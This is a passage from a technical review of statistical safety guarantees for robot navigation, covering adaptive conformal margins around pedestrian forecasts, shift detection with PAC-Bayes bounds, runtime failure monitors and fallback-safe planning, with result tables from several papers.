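| Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The adaptive drone made much smaller detours, but its planner failed in almost a fifth of the runs, and the collision figures exclude those runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large, and suggest backup controllers. On these numbers, the Kalman filter would be the better choice for a drone without a backup controller, even though its margins depend on a stronger assumption.

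### A learned policy that receives the margins

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the planner with a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). The network's inputs include forecasts of each person's next five positions and an adaptive estimate of each forecast's error.

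Each forecast distance for each person has three error estimators with different step sizes, which adjust their estimates directly in metres. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, an estimator adds 9 centimetres after a miss and subtracts 1 centimetre after a covered forecast. Each estimator's weight depends on its recent accuracy.

The constrained training maximises the policy's reward for reaching the goal without a collision, while keeping a separate cost near a fixed limit. The cost measures how far the robot intrudes into a zone around each person's current position and into circles around the next two predicted positions. The radii of these circles include the adaptive estimate. A multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Intrusions provide feedback much more often than collisions, which are too rare to guide training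 well.

Yao and colleagues simulated 20 people in a 12 by 12 metre area, who ignored the robot and avoided each other using a rule called ORCA. Three tests changed these conditions. One let a fifth of the people move at up to 2 metres per second, another replaced ORCA with the social force model, in which people repel each other, and the third arranged people in tight groups. The baselines include ORCA and the social force model used as robot controllers, a model predictive controller, and two earlier learned policies, SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

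| Method | Training conditions | Rushing people | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force rule | 15.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| ORCA rule | 67.8% | 60.3% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Model predictive control | 73.8% | 49.8% | 89.8% | 69.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 69.7% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Learned policy, no uncertainty | 92.7% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 71.1% |
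| Learned policy, uncertainty as input only | 94.1% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Full method, constant-velocity forecasts | 96.0% | 87.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Full method, learned forecasts | 96.93% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

Every learned policy did better in the social force test than in training, so that shift was harmless. Rushing people were the hardest for the full method, raising its collision rate from 2.9% to about 12.8%. In that test, giving the policy the uncertainty as an input added only about 3 percentage points, and the constraint added another 10. The constraint also made the robot take about four seconds longer to reach its goal.

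The experiment does not include a constrained policy with fixed margins. Some of the gain may therefore come from training the robot to keep its distance rather than from adapting the margins.

The method's performance also depends on the training conditions. Yao and colleagues trained it among people who step aside for the robot, then tested it among people who ignore the robot. The robot collided in 49.5% of runs. Adaptive estimates did not make up for the policy having learned to rely on people to move. A policy trained among people who ignore the robot collided in less than 0.1% of runs when tested among people who step aside, so the harder conditions are better for training.

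The theory limits how often forecast errors exceed the adaptive estimates, but it doesn't guarantee any of these success rates. Measured coverage was between 90.2% and 92.3% for a 90% target. The guarantee is weak for any one person because the estimators restart with each new person. If errors never exceed 1 metre and someone is visible for 50 steps, a single estimator that starts at 10 centimetres with a step size of 0.1 could underestimate the error in almost 30% of those steps without violating its long-run limit. In the one example that Yao and colleagues plot, the underestimates came soon after the person appeared, when the predictor had little data. A person who comes round a corner close to the robot would be in that early phase.

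On a physical robot, the estimated error fell to almost zero about three seconds after a pedestrian stopped behind the robot. This avoids unnecessary detours while the pedestrian stands still, but leaves very little margin if they start walking again.

### Planning first and checking afterwards

Updating the margin in metres also helps when errors exceed every past score. The original rule can then only jump from the largest score to infinity, whereas a direct update can pass the largest score in small steps. It may take too many steps, though. At 9 centimetres per miss, going from 30 centimetres to 1 metre takes eight misses. In *CUQDS*, Huang, He and Miao apply a similar direct update to forecasts of vehicle movements. They start from a threshold computed on validation data, which should reduce early misses, but they don't connect the forecasts to a planner.

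Research on adaptive margins in crowds is still active, and *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) is among the latest papers. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, change both the update rule and the way the planner uses the margin. Their margin for each forecast distance is

q = P + K · tan(G · ln(k + 1)/(c(k + 1))).

P is the direct update, which rises after a miss and falls after a covered forecast. G is the number of misses so far in excess of the permitted share, k is the step number, and K and c are constants. Engineers call this proportional-integral control because the correction depends on both the latest error and the accumulated excess. The second term is small while the excess is small and becomes infinite if the excess reaches a limit, which forces the next forecast to be covered. Each forecast is compared with the margin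 the robot used when it made that forecast, so the delay does not distort the count.

The miss rate for one-step forecasts again approaches the target, but much more slowly than under the original rule. If c is 1, the proof allows the miss rate to exceed the target by 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and by 11 after a million. The score is also larger than it needs to be. It is the square root of the sum of everyone's squared errors, so if the robot mispredicts twelve people by 20 centimetres each, the score is 69 centimetres. The planner applies a margin based on this score to every person. The proof would also hold if the score were the largest single error, which is 20 centimetres in this example.

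The planner follows a relax-then-verify scheme. It first computes a path with the margins as soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty, so it can still return a path when the margins leave no room. It then checks whether the path clears every person by the full margin at each of the next 12 steps. If it doesn't, the robot tests a small set of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

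The resulting theorem gives an upper limit on the share of time steps at which the robot is too close to someone. The limit is the permitted miss rate plus three terms: the slowly shrinking excess, the share of steps with an undetected person, and the share of steps with no certified action. The last two can be any size, and the reported metrics don't include them, so a reader cannot calculate the limit for the tested robot.

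Guo and colleagues compared three update rules in simulation, with eight pedestrians walking in different directions and a shift that the paper barely describes.

| Update rule | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal, as in Dixit and colleagues | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Direct update only | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Direct update with accumulated excess | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

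Under the shift, the original rule repeatedly produced infinite margins and the robot rarely arrived in time, which supports using a direct update. The evidence for the accumulated term is weak, because it made the margins more accurate for forecasts 12 steps ahead but slightly less accurate at 6 steps, and it did not change the collision rate. Neither direct rule was safer than the original. A run counts as successful even if the robot hits someone on the way, so a 100% success rate can include collisions in a fifth of runs. The main comparison in the paper used only ten trials per setting, and if this one did too, rates of 10% and 20% differ by a single run.

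The verification step increased the average closest distance from 52 to 56 centimetres and added two seconds to the journey. A planner that enforced the margins through very high penalties kept a distance of 65 centimetres but took 47 seconds instead of 29.

### Adapting or preparing in advance

The main argument for adaptation is that nobody has to choose a radius, the largest shift the margin should cover. A fixed robust margin protects only against shifts within that radius, and it makes the robot take detours even when conditions are normal. An adaptive margin can shrink in normal conditions and grow when they change, whether because of nightfall, a new building or the robot's own behaviour.

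The main argument against adjusting the margin during operation is that it widens only after a miss. If a robot moves from an office to a school, it will still be using a margin suited to office workers when the first child runs towards it. A robust margin with a large enough radius would already be wide enough.

How serious this is depends on where the misses happen. A wrong forecast about a child at the far end of a corridor does no harm, because the robot is too far away to hit the child. If all the people in view share one margin, as in CoCoNav, the robot can use such distant misses to widen it before anyone comes close. If each person has a separate estimate, as in the method of Yao and colleagues, the robot can't apply what it learns from one child to the next. A shared margin doesn't help if people change their behaviour only when the robot is near them, because the misses that show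 the margin is too small then happen at the most dangerous distance.

Adaptation also depends on the robot observing where people actually are. If the detector fails to find a person, the robot has no forecast to check and so records no error, and the margin may keep shrinking while the robot drives towards them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration ignores perception errors. A monitor that checks the camera images could raise an alarm in this case without waiting for a forecast to fail.

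## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

Many monitors that check camera images compute an anomaly score, which should rise as conditions become less familiar. One such score is the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds an image. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

### Setting the threshold on familiar data

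The engineer can use the conformal rule to set the anomaly score's alarm threshold. To do this, the engineer runs the robot through familiar episodes not used in training, records the highest anomaly score in each, and applies the rule to these maxima, with the permitted false-alarm rate in place of the failure probability. If the next episode is exchangeable with these, it triggers a false alarm with probability at most that rate.

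The calibration unit matters as much for alarms as for margins. *MOON* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow written route instructions. Its calibration episodes are unused paths through the training scenes, but its test episodes take place in new scenes. On the R2R-CE benchmark, the nominal false-alarm rate was 10% and the measured rate was 13.0%. On RxR-CE, the nominal rate was 7.5% and the measured rate was 8.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

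Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 missions are dangerous, and a monitor detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It gives 18 justified alarms and 49 false ones. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays justified ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, the detector that best separated unfamiliar from familiar conditions took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in validation data from familiar conditions, and many anomalous scores stayed below it until late in the episode.

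### Why familiar data cannot limit missed shifts

Data from familiar conditions determine a monitor's false-alarm rate but contain no information about its scores in unfamiliar conditions. An autoencoder might reconstruct an image of a glass wall as well as one of an open corridor. If the scores near glass have the same distribution as in familiar conditions, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 95% of episodes with glass walls, even though it meets its specified false-alarm rate.

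Small shifts are hard to detect from a single episode, whatever score the monitor uses. The probability of an alarm can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. If that distance is 10%, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift in at most 15% of episodes. Combining evidence from many episodes makes detection more likely, but the robot has to complete those episodes first.

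To limit misses, an engineer therefore needs either examples of the shift or an assumption about it. Suppose the engineer records 19 episodes in which rain made the perception system fail and sets the threshold at the lowest anomaly score among them. If the next such failure is exchangeable with these, the monitor misses it with probability at most 1/20. This bound doesn't apply to failures caused by glass walls. Sinha and colleagues argue in their system-level paper that provable safety is virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally can't identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component.

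Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, rely on an assumption. Their monitor follows the errors of a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. In normal traffic, these errors already switch between a low and a high level, so one large error is weak evidence of a shift. The monitor divides the errors into short blocks, measures the distance D between each block's distribution and the familiar one, and updates a running total:

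W ← max(0, W + D − ζ).

The detector raises an alarm when the running total W exceeds a limit b. For each block, it adds the distance D to W and subtracts an offset ζ, which keeps W near zero in normal traffic. If ζ is 0.2 and a shift raises D to 0.5, W grows by 0.3 per block and passes a limit of 2 after seven blocks. If the shift raises D only to 0.15, W keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may never come. The delay guarantee therefore requires ζ to be smaller than the distance the shift produces, which nobody can check before seeing the shift. A larger b makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

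Guo and Su tested the monitor on three driving datasets. They set the threshold to detect 95% of shifted cases, which requires examples of the shift. At that threshold, the monitor also flagged 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed urban traffic and 39% in unstructured urban traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36%, 43% and 51%.

In another driving study, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the monitor took 8.2 steps to raise an alarm when it had the exact error distribution after the shift, and 12.4 steps when it had no such information. The false-alarm rate stayed stable because it depends only on the error distribution before the shift.

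### Using failures as evidence of a shift

A monitor that compares new images with familiar ones will also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as new paint. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count new conditions as a shift only if they make the robot perform worse on average, for example by colliding more often. They use a PAC-Bayes bound to limit how badly the robot should perform on average in the training distribution. If it does much worse than the bound in deployment, the conditions have probably changed.

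Farid and colleagues use a version of the bound that holds for a single policy, drawn once, so that every deployment episode tests the same policy. This version is looser than the usual bound, which assumes a new policy is drawn for each episode. With 10,000 training environments and 99% confidence, the single-policy bound adds at least 3.3 percentage points to the training cost, compared with 2.2 for the usual bound.

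Suppose the bound is 12%, and the robot fails in five of its first ten episodes at a new site. The null hypothesis is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, so the true failure rate is at most 12%. The p-value is the probability of at least five failures in ten if that is true. A Chernoff bound limits it to

e^(−n · kl(c‖q)),

where n is the number of episodes, c the observed failure rate, q the 12% bound and kl the same measure of surprise that gives the sharper PAC-Bayes bound. For five failures, kl(0.5‖0.12) is about 0.431, so the p-value is at most e^(−4.31), or about 0.013. Farid and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2n(c − q)²), which is simpler but weaker.

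| Failures in ten episodes | Exact binomial p-value | Chernoff bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 0.010 |

At a 5% significance level, the test needs four failures with the exact calculation, five with Chernoff and six with Hoeffding. The exact calculation works only for yes-or-no failures, while the two bounds also cover graded costs, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. If the 12% bound itself holds with 99% confidence, the engineer should add 1 percentage point to the false-alarm rate. The engineer should also fix the number of episodes in advance, because checking the p-value after every episode gives the test several chances to raise a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work.

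The test misses less harmful shifts more often. If the true failure rate rises to 50%, ten episodes contain at least five failures 62% of the time. If it rises to 30%, still well above the promised 12%, this happens only 15% of the time.

### What the false-negative bound covers

Farid and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses confidence intervals to bound both false positives and false negatives. Its three possible outputs are "out of distribution", "within distribution" and "unknown". A false negative is an output of "within distribution" under harmful conditions. "Unknown" never counts as an error, so a detector that always gave this output would satisfy both bounds. The false-negative bound therefore does not limit how often a harmful shift passes without an alarm.

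A reliable robot will rarely get a "within distribution" result. Suppose PAC-Bayes bounds place the original failure rate between 5% and 12%, and the engineer allows a false-negative rate of 5%, of which 1 percentage point covers the chance that the lower bound is wrong. The formula then requires at least 644 new episodes without a failure before the result can be "within distribution". For a company deciding whether it can open a new site, "unknown" is by far the most likely result of a short trial.

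### Drone tests with harmless and harmful changes

In the navigation experiments, a small drone flew among cylinders. A neural network chose one of several prerecorded manoeuvres from a depth image. The penalty was 1 for touching an obstacle and fell to 0 at a chosen distance from the obstacle. The team trained a prior in 10,000 simulated environments and the final policy in another 10,000, then tested the detectors on 2,000 batches of ten environments at each level of difficulty.

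The detectors met their guaranteed error rates but often returned "unknown" when the cost had changed only slightly. The team compared them with two monitors that use the policy network's confidence to detect unfamiliar conditions. In one experiment with four randomly placed obstacles, the average cost was almost the same as in training, but the two confidence monitors raised an alarm in 100% and 98.6% of batches, compared with 0.1% for the cost-based test. However, the confidence monitors detected small harmful shifts more often.

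The physical tests had ten flights per condition.

| Condition | Result of the cost-based test |
|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles than in training | No alarm |
| Smaller gaps between obstacles | No alarm, although this setting was harder |
| Wind from a fan, up to about 5 m/s | Alarm at the highest wind speed |

The wind result shows a clear advantage of measuring cost. Wind does not appear in a depth image, so a monitor that checks only the policy's input or output cannot detect it. With the smaller gaps, the test reached only 81% confidence, below the 95% it requires, so the drone would have kept flying in harder conditions without an alarm.

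The main drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before the test can detect unfamiliar conditions. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using predicted costs in future. Graded costs already help because near misses count as evidence. In the physical tests, a drone that passed 15 centimetres from an obstacle was assigned half the cost of a collision. Even so, the test is better suited to a supervised, low-speed trial than to a robot already working among people.

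### Predicting a failure during the episode

To warn of failures before they happen, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, train a second neural network to predict from the robot's recent sensor readings whether the current episode will end in failure. An episode counts as an error if the network raises an alarm when the robot would have succeeded, or if the robot fails with no alarm beforehand. Because each episode either counts as an error or doesn't, a PAC-Bayes bound on the average error follows in the same way as for a navigation policy.

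The bound applies to new environments from the same distribution as the training environments. It covers an unfamiliar arrangement of cylinders but not an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. Within that distribution, the method can limit misses because the training set contains examples of the policy failing. In 10,000 training environments, a policy that crashes a quarter of the time produces about 2,500 such examples, while one that crashes once in every 1,000 environments produces about ten, which is too few for a useful bound on misses.

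A low total error can also be misleading if failures are rare. In an example from the paper, one episode in eight fails, and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successes that it interrupts. Training can put more weight on misses, but this leads to more false alarms.

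The experiments again used a drone among cylinders, with 10,000 environments for the prior and 10,000 for the bound. The predictor received 20 depth images a second and used the latest four. The drone needed about half a second to stop, so an alarm had to come at least ten images before the collision. In the harder setting, some obstacles were hidden behind others.

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
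|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the policy fails | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed prediction error at most | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Prediction error in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Prediction errors in physical flights | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong in 25.3% and 51.4% of episodes, so the guarantees are informative. In the physical flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures, and its three errors were all false alarms. With only 11 failures, however, the true miss rate could still be over 20%.

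### Alarms on time and alarms too late

In continuous navigation, an alarm must leave the robot enough time to respond. The table shows results for two systems from 2026, including a comparison with conventional distance-based detectors.

| Monitor and test | False alarms | Failures without a useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| *MOON*, R2R-CE | 13.0% of successful episodes | 43.7% had no alarm |
| *MOON*, RxR-CE | 8.0% of successful episodes | 54.2% had no alarm |
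| *Dual Stress*, simulated traffic | At most 10% of harmless runs when tuned | 31% of avoidable collisions had no timely alarm |
| Distance-based detectors, same traffic | At most 10% of harmless runs when tuned | 53% of avoidable collisions had no timely alarm |

In *MOON*, the median alarm came 13 steps after the robot left the correct route on R2R-CE and 21 steps after on RxR-CE. Among the R2R-CE episodes with an alarm, the recovery policy completed about 164 of the 375 that would otherwise have failed, but it caused failure in about 68 of the 152 that would otherwise have succeeded. Acting on the alarms therefore produced a net gain of about 96 successful episodes, although almost three in ten alarms were false.

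The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the response as well as the monitor, and it can be quite different if the robot can only stop and start again. *RESCUE* (2026) studies this case for robots that handle objects. Under its cost model, even if a detector identified every failure immediately, never intervening would be better once false alarms occurred in more than about 3% of episodes.

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) uses information that a model predictive controller already computes. The controller treats each obstacle as a constraint, and its solver calculates a multiplier for each constraint. The multiplier measures how much the plan's objective would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. A large multiplier means that avoiding the obstacle takes a lot of braking or steering. The monitor adds up the multipliers and raises an alarm when the sum rises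 too far above its initial level.

This sum measures how hard it is to escape rather than how close the obstacle is. In six pairs of simulated runs, another car cut in along exactly the same path relative to the robot. The sum stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was open, but the alarm went off every time that lane was blocked.

In the main test, a simulated one-tenth-scale car met six others crossing its path. Chahine and colleagues tuned all thresholds on 500 scenarios and tested them on 2,000 new ones, which contained 309 collisions that timely braking could have prevented. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment to brake. The multiplier alarm was timely in 213 cases, compared with 146 for a set of 15 distance-based detectors. In 78 cases, both alarms came too late, typically by 0.05 seconds.

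The team then repeated the 85 runs in which only the multiplier alarm had gone off in time, this time braking as soon as it did. This avoided 82 of the 85 collisions. Chahine and colleagues note that they have not yet compared this with braking at moments without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from braking in general.

They also kept the thresholds fixed while changing the conditions in 11 ways. Changes to the car's mass, tyre friction or motor strength made little difference to the share of avoidable collisions that only the multiplier alarm caught in time. A sensor delay of 100 milliseconds had a much larger effect, raising the number of avoidable collisions from 309 to 969 and reducing that share from 27.5% to 19.8%. The other cars always moved at constant speed, so the experiment does not show how the alarm would work among people who change direction.

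### Planning so that the fallback stays possible

Braking was the right response in that simulation, but stopping can create a new danger. For example, a drone that loses its vision over a busy road cannot safely land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that changes the robot's normal plan so that a safe fallback is available at every step.

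The engineer first defines a recovery set of states in which the robot can remain safe without the suspect perception system. For the drone, this could be every landed position away from the road. At each step, the planner computes two plans that start with the same command. The normal plan heads towards the goal, and the fallback plan uses only the remaining reliable sensors. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any disturbance within known limits and any perception error within a stated tolerance.

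If there is no alarm, the robot carries out that command and plans again. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot is already one step into a valid fallback plan and follows the rest of it without a new position estimate from the failed perception system. Before an alarm, the planner can always find a solution because it can reuse the rest of the previous fallback plan and then remain in the recovery set.

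In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. With this method, it slowed down before the road, keeping a landing place on the near side within reach, and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching the far side. A second controller began computing a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. The simulated monitor was perfect, so this test shows the value of the planning but not how reliable a real monitor would be.

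The safety proof requires known equations of motion, disturbances within known limits, exact readings from the remaining sensors and a feasible plan at the start. The alarm must also come no later than the first perception error above the tolerance. Raising the tolerance triggers the fallback less often but makes normal driving more cautious.

To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues use recorded perception faults. From each calibration run with a fault, they take the anomaly score at the first moment when the error exceeds the tolerance. With m such scores, the probability of missing a fault is at most

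δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV,

where δ is the chosen risk and TV is the total variation distance between the faults in calibration and those in deployment. With 60 recorded faults and δ = 5%, the limit is 6.6% if the faults come from the same distribution, and 16.6% if TV is 10%. A total limit of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults even without any shift. The quality of the anomaly score affects only the number of false alarms.

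Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in a flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The perception network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test runs also included rain, snow and night. An autoencoder produced the anomaly score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs under the same mix of conditions and tested it on 900 more.

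The miss rate stayed within its limit at every risk level, and false alarms were close to zero for limits of 5% or higher. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted part of the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have failed, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

The conditions were new to the perception network, but the monitor's calibration runs included the same weather. If the aircraft met a kind of fault absent from those runs, TV could be large, and Sinha and colleagues note that it has no tight bound without further assumptions. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so an aircraft that stops for a brief shower would stay on the runway until someone restarts it.

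## Comparing the data and caution each guarantee requires

A guarantee can cause unnecessary emergency stops or require a margin so wide that the robot can't pass between two people. Margins are easy to compare because many methods turn the same list of scores into a distance in metres.

### One calibration set, several margins

Suppose an engineer has recorded 200 representative episodes and scored each by its largest error in predicted position. The robot is allowed to fail in up to 10% of episodes, so the plain conformal rule uses the 181st smallest score, because ⌈201 × 0.9⌉ = 181. Let that score be 0.42 metres, the 191st 0.55 metres, the 193rd 0.60 metres and the 199th 0.90 metres.

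The robot is 0.5 metres wide and has to pass through a 2.0-metre gap between two people. That leaves 1.5 metres of free space, so the margin can be at most 0.75 metres on each side. If the robot must also keep a minimum distance from people, that distance is subtracted from the 0.75 metres.

| What the engineer allows for | Threshold | Margin | Can the robot pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 181st score | 0.42 m | Yes |
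| Every error up to 0.20 m larger | 181st score plus 0.20 m | 0.62 m | Yes |
| Total variation of 0.05 | 191st score | 0.55 m | Yes |
| Total variation of 0.05, and every error up to 0.20 m larger | 191st score plus 0.20 m | 0.75 m | Only just |
| Half the episodes at night instead of a fifth | 193rd score | 0.60 m | Yes |
| Total variation of 0.09 | 199th score | 0.90 m | No |
| Total variation of 0.10 or more | None | Infinite | No |

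The night-time row uses reweighted scores, assuming that 40 of the 200 episodes took place at night and that these 40 include all the largest errors.

The kind of shift an engineer assumes matters as much as its size. A total variation of 0.09 leaves about nine in ten episodes unchanged, while a knocked camera that adds up to 20 centimetres to every error may change every episode. Yet the robot can pass with an allowance for the camera and is stuck with an allowance for the total variation shift. Total variation lets the changed episodes be arbitrarily bad, so the threshold has to move into the tail of the scores, where its size depends on a few unusual recordings. Here, moving from the 191st to the 199th score adds 35 centimetres. The allowance for the camera is 20 centimetres whatever the tail looks like. Radii on different scales also can't be compared directly. A KL radius of 0.02 leads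 to the 191st score, and a KL radius of 0.144 leads to the 199th.

The adaptive rule starts from the same margin of 0.42 metres. With these 200 scores and a step size of 0.05, one miss moves the threshold to the 190th score, and a second miss in a row moves it to the 199th, which closes the gap. After eight covered steps, the margin returns to 0.55 metres. The fixed margin for a total variation of 0.09 would keep the gap closed all day.

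### Minimum calibration sizes

The plain rule has a finite threshold only if the accepted failure probability is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of scores. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) states this condition for a robot that balances on a ball. The first column below gives the minimum set sizes that follow from it. The second column gives the minimum sizes for a calibration-conditional guarantee, which must hold with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set the engineer has collected.

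| Accepted failure probability | Scores needed on average over calibration sets | Scores needed for the set in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The numbers in the second column are larger because that guarantee limits the chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold covers too few episodes. The widest finite threshold is the largest calibration score. It covers less than 90% of future episodes only if all n calibration scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% at n = 29. With nine scores, coverage averages 90%, but about 13% of calibration sets give a threshold that covers less than 80% of episodes.

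These are minimum sizes, and at those sizes a single odd recording can set the margin. With 200 scores, the calibration-conditional guarantee requires much less extra caution. The plain threshold, the 181st score, covers less than 90% in about 47% of calibration sets, and using the 188th score instead reduces that to about 3%. In the example, the new margin would lie between 0.42 and 0.55 metres, so the robot could still pass.

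The minimum number of calibration trajectories rises if the engineer splits the failure probability across time steps. *Safe-Ballbot* calibrates each step of the forecast at the full failure probability, so its guarantee covers one step at a time. A guarantee for the whole plan would require the split, and 200 trajectories would then be too few to give a finite threshold for a 21-step plan with a 10% target. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses one score per trajectory, so its minimum stays at nine trajectories.

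Scores also have to be counted in the units the claim is about. For a claim about the next building, 10,000 frames from one building count as one example, because unusually good lighting there could make every error smaller. One example can't guarantee a failure probability below 50%. If the 200 scores above came from only four buildings, the lowest failure probability they could guarantee for a fifth would be 20%.

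### What each method needs and promises

| Method | What the engineer needs | What it promises | How excess caution shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal margin | Representative episodes | The next episode stays within the margin at the chosen rate | Detours and blocked gaps |
| PAC-Bayes certificate | Representative environments in which to run the whole robot, often 1,000 or more | A limit on the policy's average failure rate | A certified failure rate well above the measured one |
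| Margin for every viewpoint | Representative rooms that a simulator can show from many positions | Obstacles stay inside the inflated boxes whatever route the planner takes | Little free space at first, and some goals never reached |
| Updates with a sensitivity limit | New runs after every change of plan, and a limit on how strongly people react | Each new plan keeps its distance at the chosen rate | Margins that shrink slowly from a large first value |
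| Robust margin | Representative episodes and a radius | The chosen rate holds for every shift within the radius | Detours in normal conditions, or no finite margin |
| Reweighted margin | Representative episodes and a likelihood ratio | The chosen rate holds for the new mix of conditions | A wide margin set by a few heavily weighted episodes |
| Adaptive margin | Quick feedback on every forecast | The long-run share of misses approaches a target | Sudden wide margins after misses, and a robot that freezes |
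| Monitor and fallback | Familiar episodes to limit false alarms, and examples of the shift to limit misses | A switch to safer behaviour, within stated error rates | Unnecessary stops |

Excess caution is easy to overlook in published results because a robot that barely moves rarely collides. Guo and colleagues tested a controller with adaptive margins against eight simulated pedestrians walking towards the robot. Its collision rate was low, but it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for their own method, and never reached the goal within the time limit in ten runs. In a run with pedestrians walking in all directions, the adaptive-margin controller drove a loop and kept changing speed. Few papers report another useful measure, the share of time steps at which the planner finds no path.

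### Reducing caution at the same promise

The simplest way to shrink a margin is to improve the predictor, because the conformal rule gives any predictor the same coverage. At a total variation of 0.09, the robot in the example could pass if its largest errors fell by a sixth, from 0.90 to 0.75 metres. Only the largest errors matter here, so a predictor that halves the typical error but leaves the worst 10% of episodes unchanged gives the same plain margin.

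In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025), the robot forecasts the paths of only a selected subset of the obstacles it sees, using prediction models with conformal radii computed from held-out data. An engineer who reserves the best model for the people nearest the robot should also calibrate that model on people selected the same way, since they may be harder to predict than the average person.

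#### Scores that count only dangerous errors

An ordinary score treats all errors alike. If the forecast has a person walking towards the robot and the person walks away instead, the error may be two metres, and the margin around everyone grows although nobody was in danger. Shin, Lee and Yang (2025), in *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, count only errors that bring people closer than predicted. For each position x that the robot might move to, the score is

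s(x) = max(0, d(x, predicted people) − d(x, actual people)),

where d is the distance from x to the nearest person. Suppose the forecast puts the nearest person 3.0 metres from x, and the nearest person turns out to be 2.6 metres away. The score is 0.4 metres. If the forecast was also wrong by 1.5 metres about someone at the far end of the hall, the score is still 0.4, whereas the ordinary score would be at least 1.5.

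The margin now varies from place to place. If someone unexpectedly moves to the right, positions on that side need a wider margin, but positions on the left do not. By the triangle inequality, s(x) never exceeds the largest prediction error. With the same past forecasts and working level, the robot can therefore go everywhere the ordinary margin would allow, and often further. This comparison may not hold throughout a run, because each position's working level depends on its own record of misses.

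Calculating a margin for every position would take too long, so the robot calculates one for each of a limited number of plans. Its three speeds and three turning rates give nine possible first moves. For each plan, it checks how much closer people came to the planned positions than recent forecasts predicted. It then adjusts the working level with the adaptive rule.

Shin and colleagues tested this on recordings of real pedestrians in five places, with a target miss rate of 10%. Each table cell gives the figure for ordinary adaptive margins first, then the figure for egocentric ones. Each step lasted 0.4 seconds, and runs ended after 100 steps, or 300 in the university scene.

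| Scene | Steps too close to someone | Steps at which the planner found no path | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara 1 | 4.2% / 3.4% | 49.1% / 18.5% | 91 / 65 |
| Zara 2 | 2.9% / 1.6% | 67.2% / 37.1% | 93 / 96 |
| Hotel | 2.0% / 0.5% | 50.5% / 46.7% | 81 / 69 |
| ETH | 1.7% / 1.2% | 32.0% / 73.7% | 79 / 100 |
| University | 0% / 9.3% | 34.4% / 68.4% | 300 / 262 |

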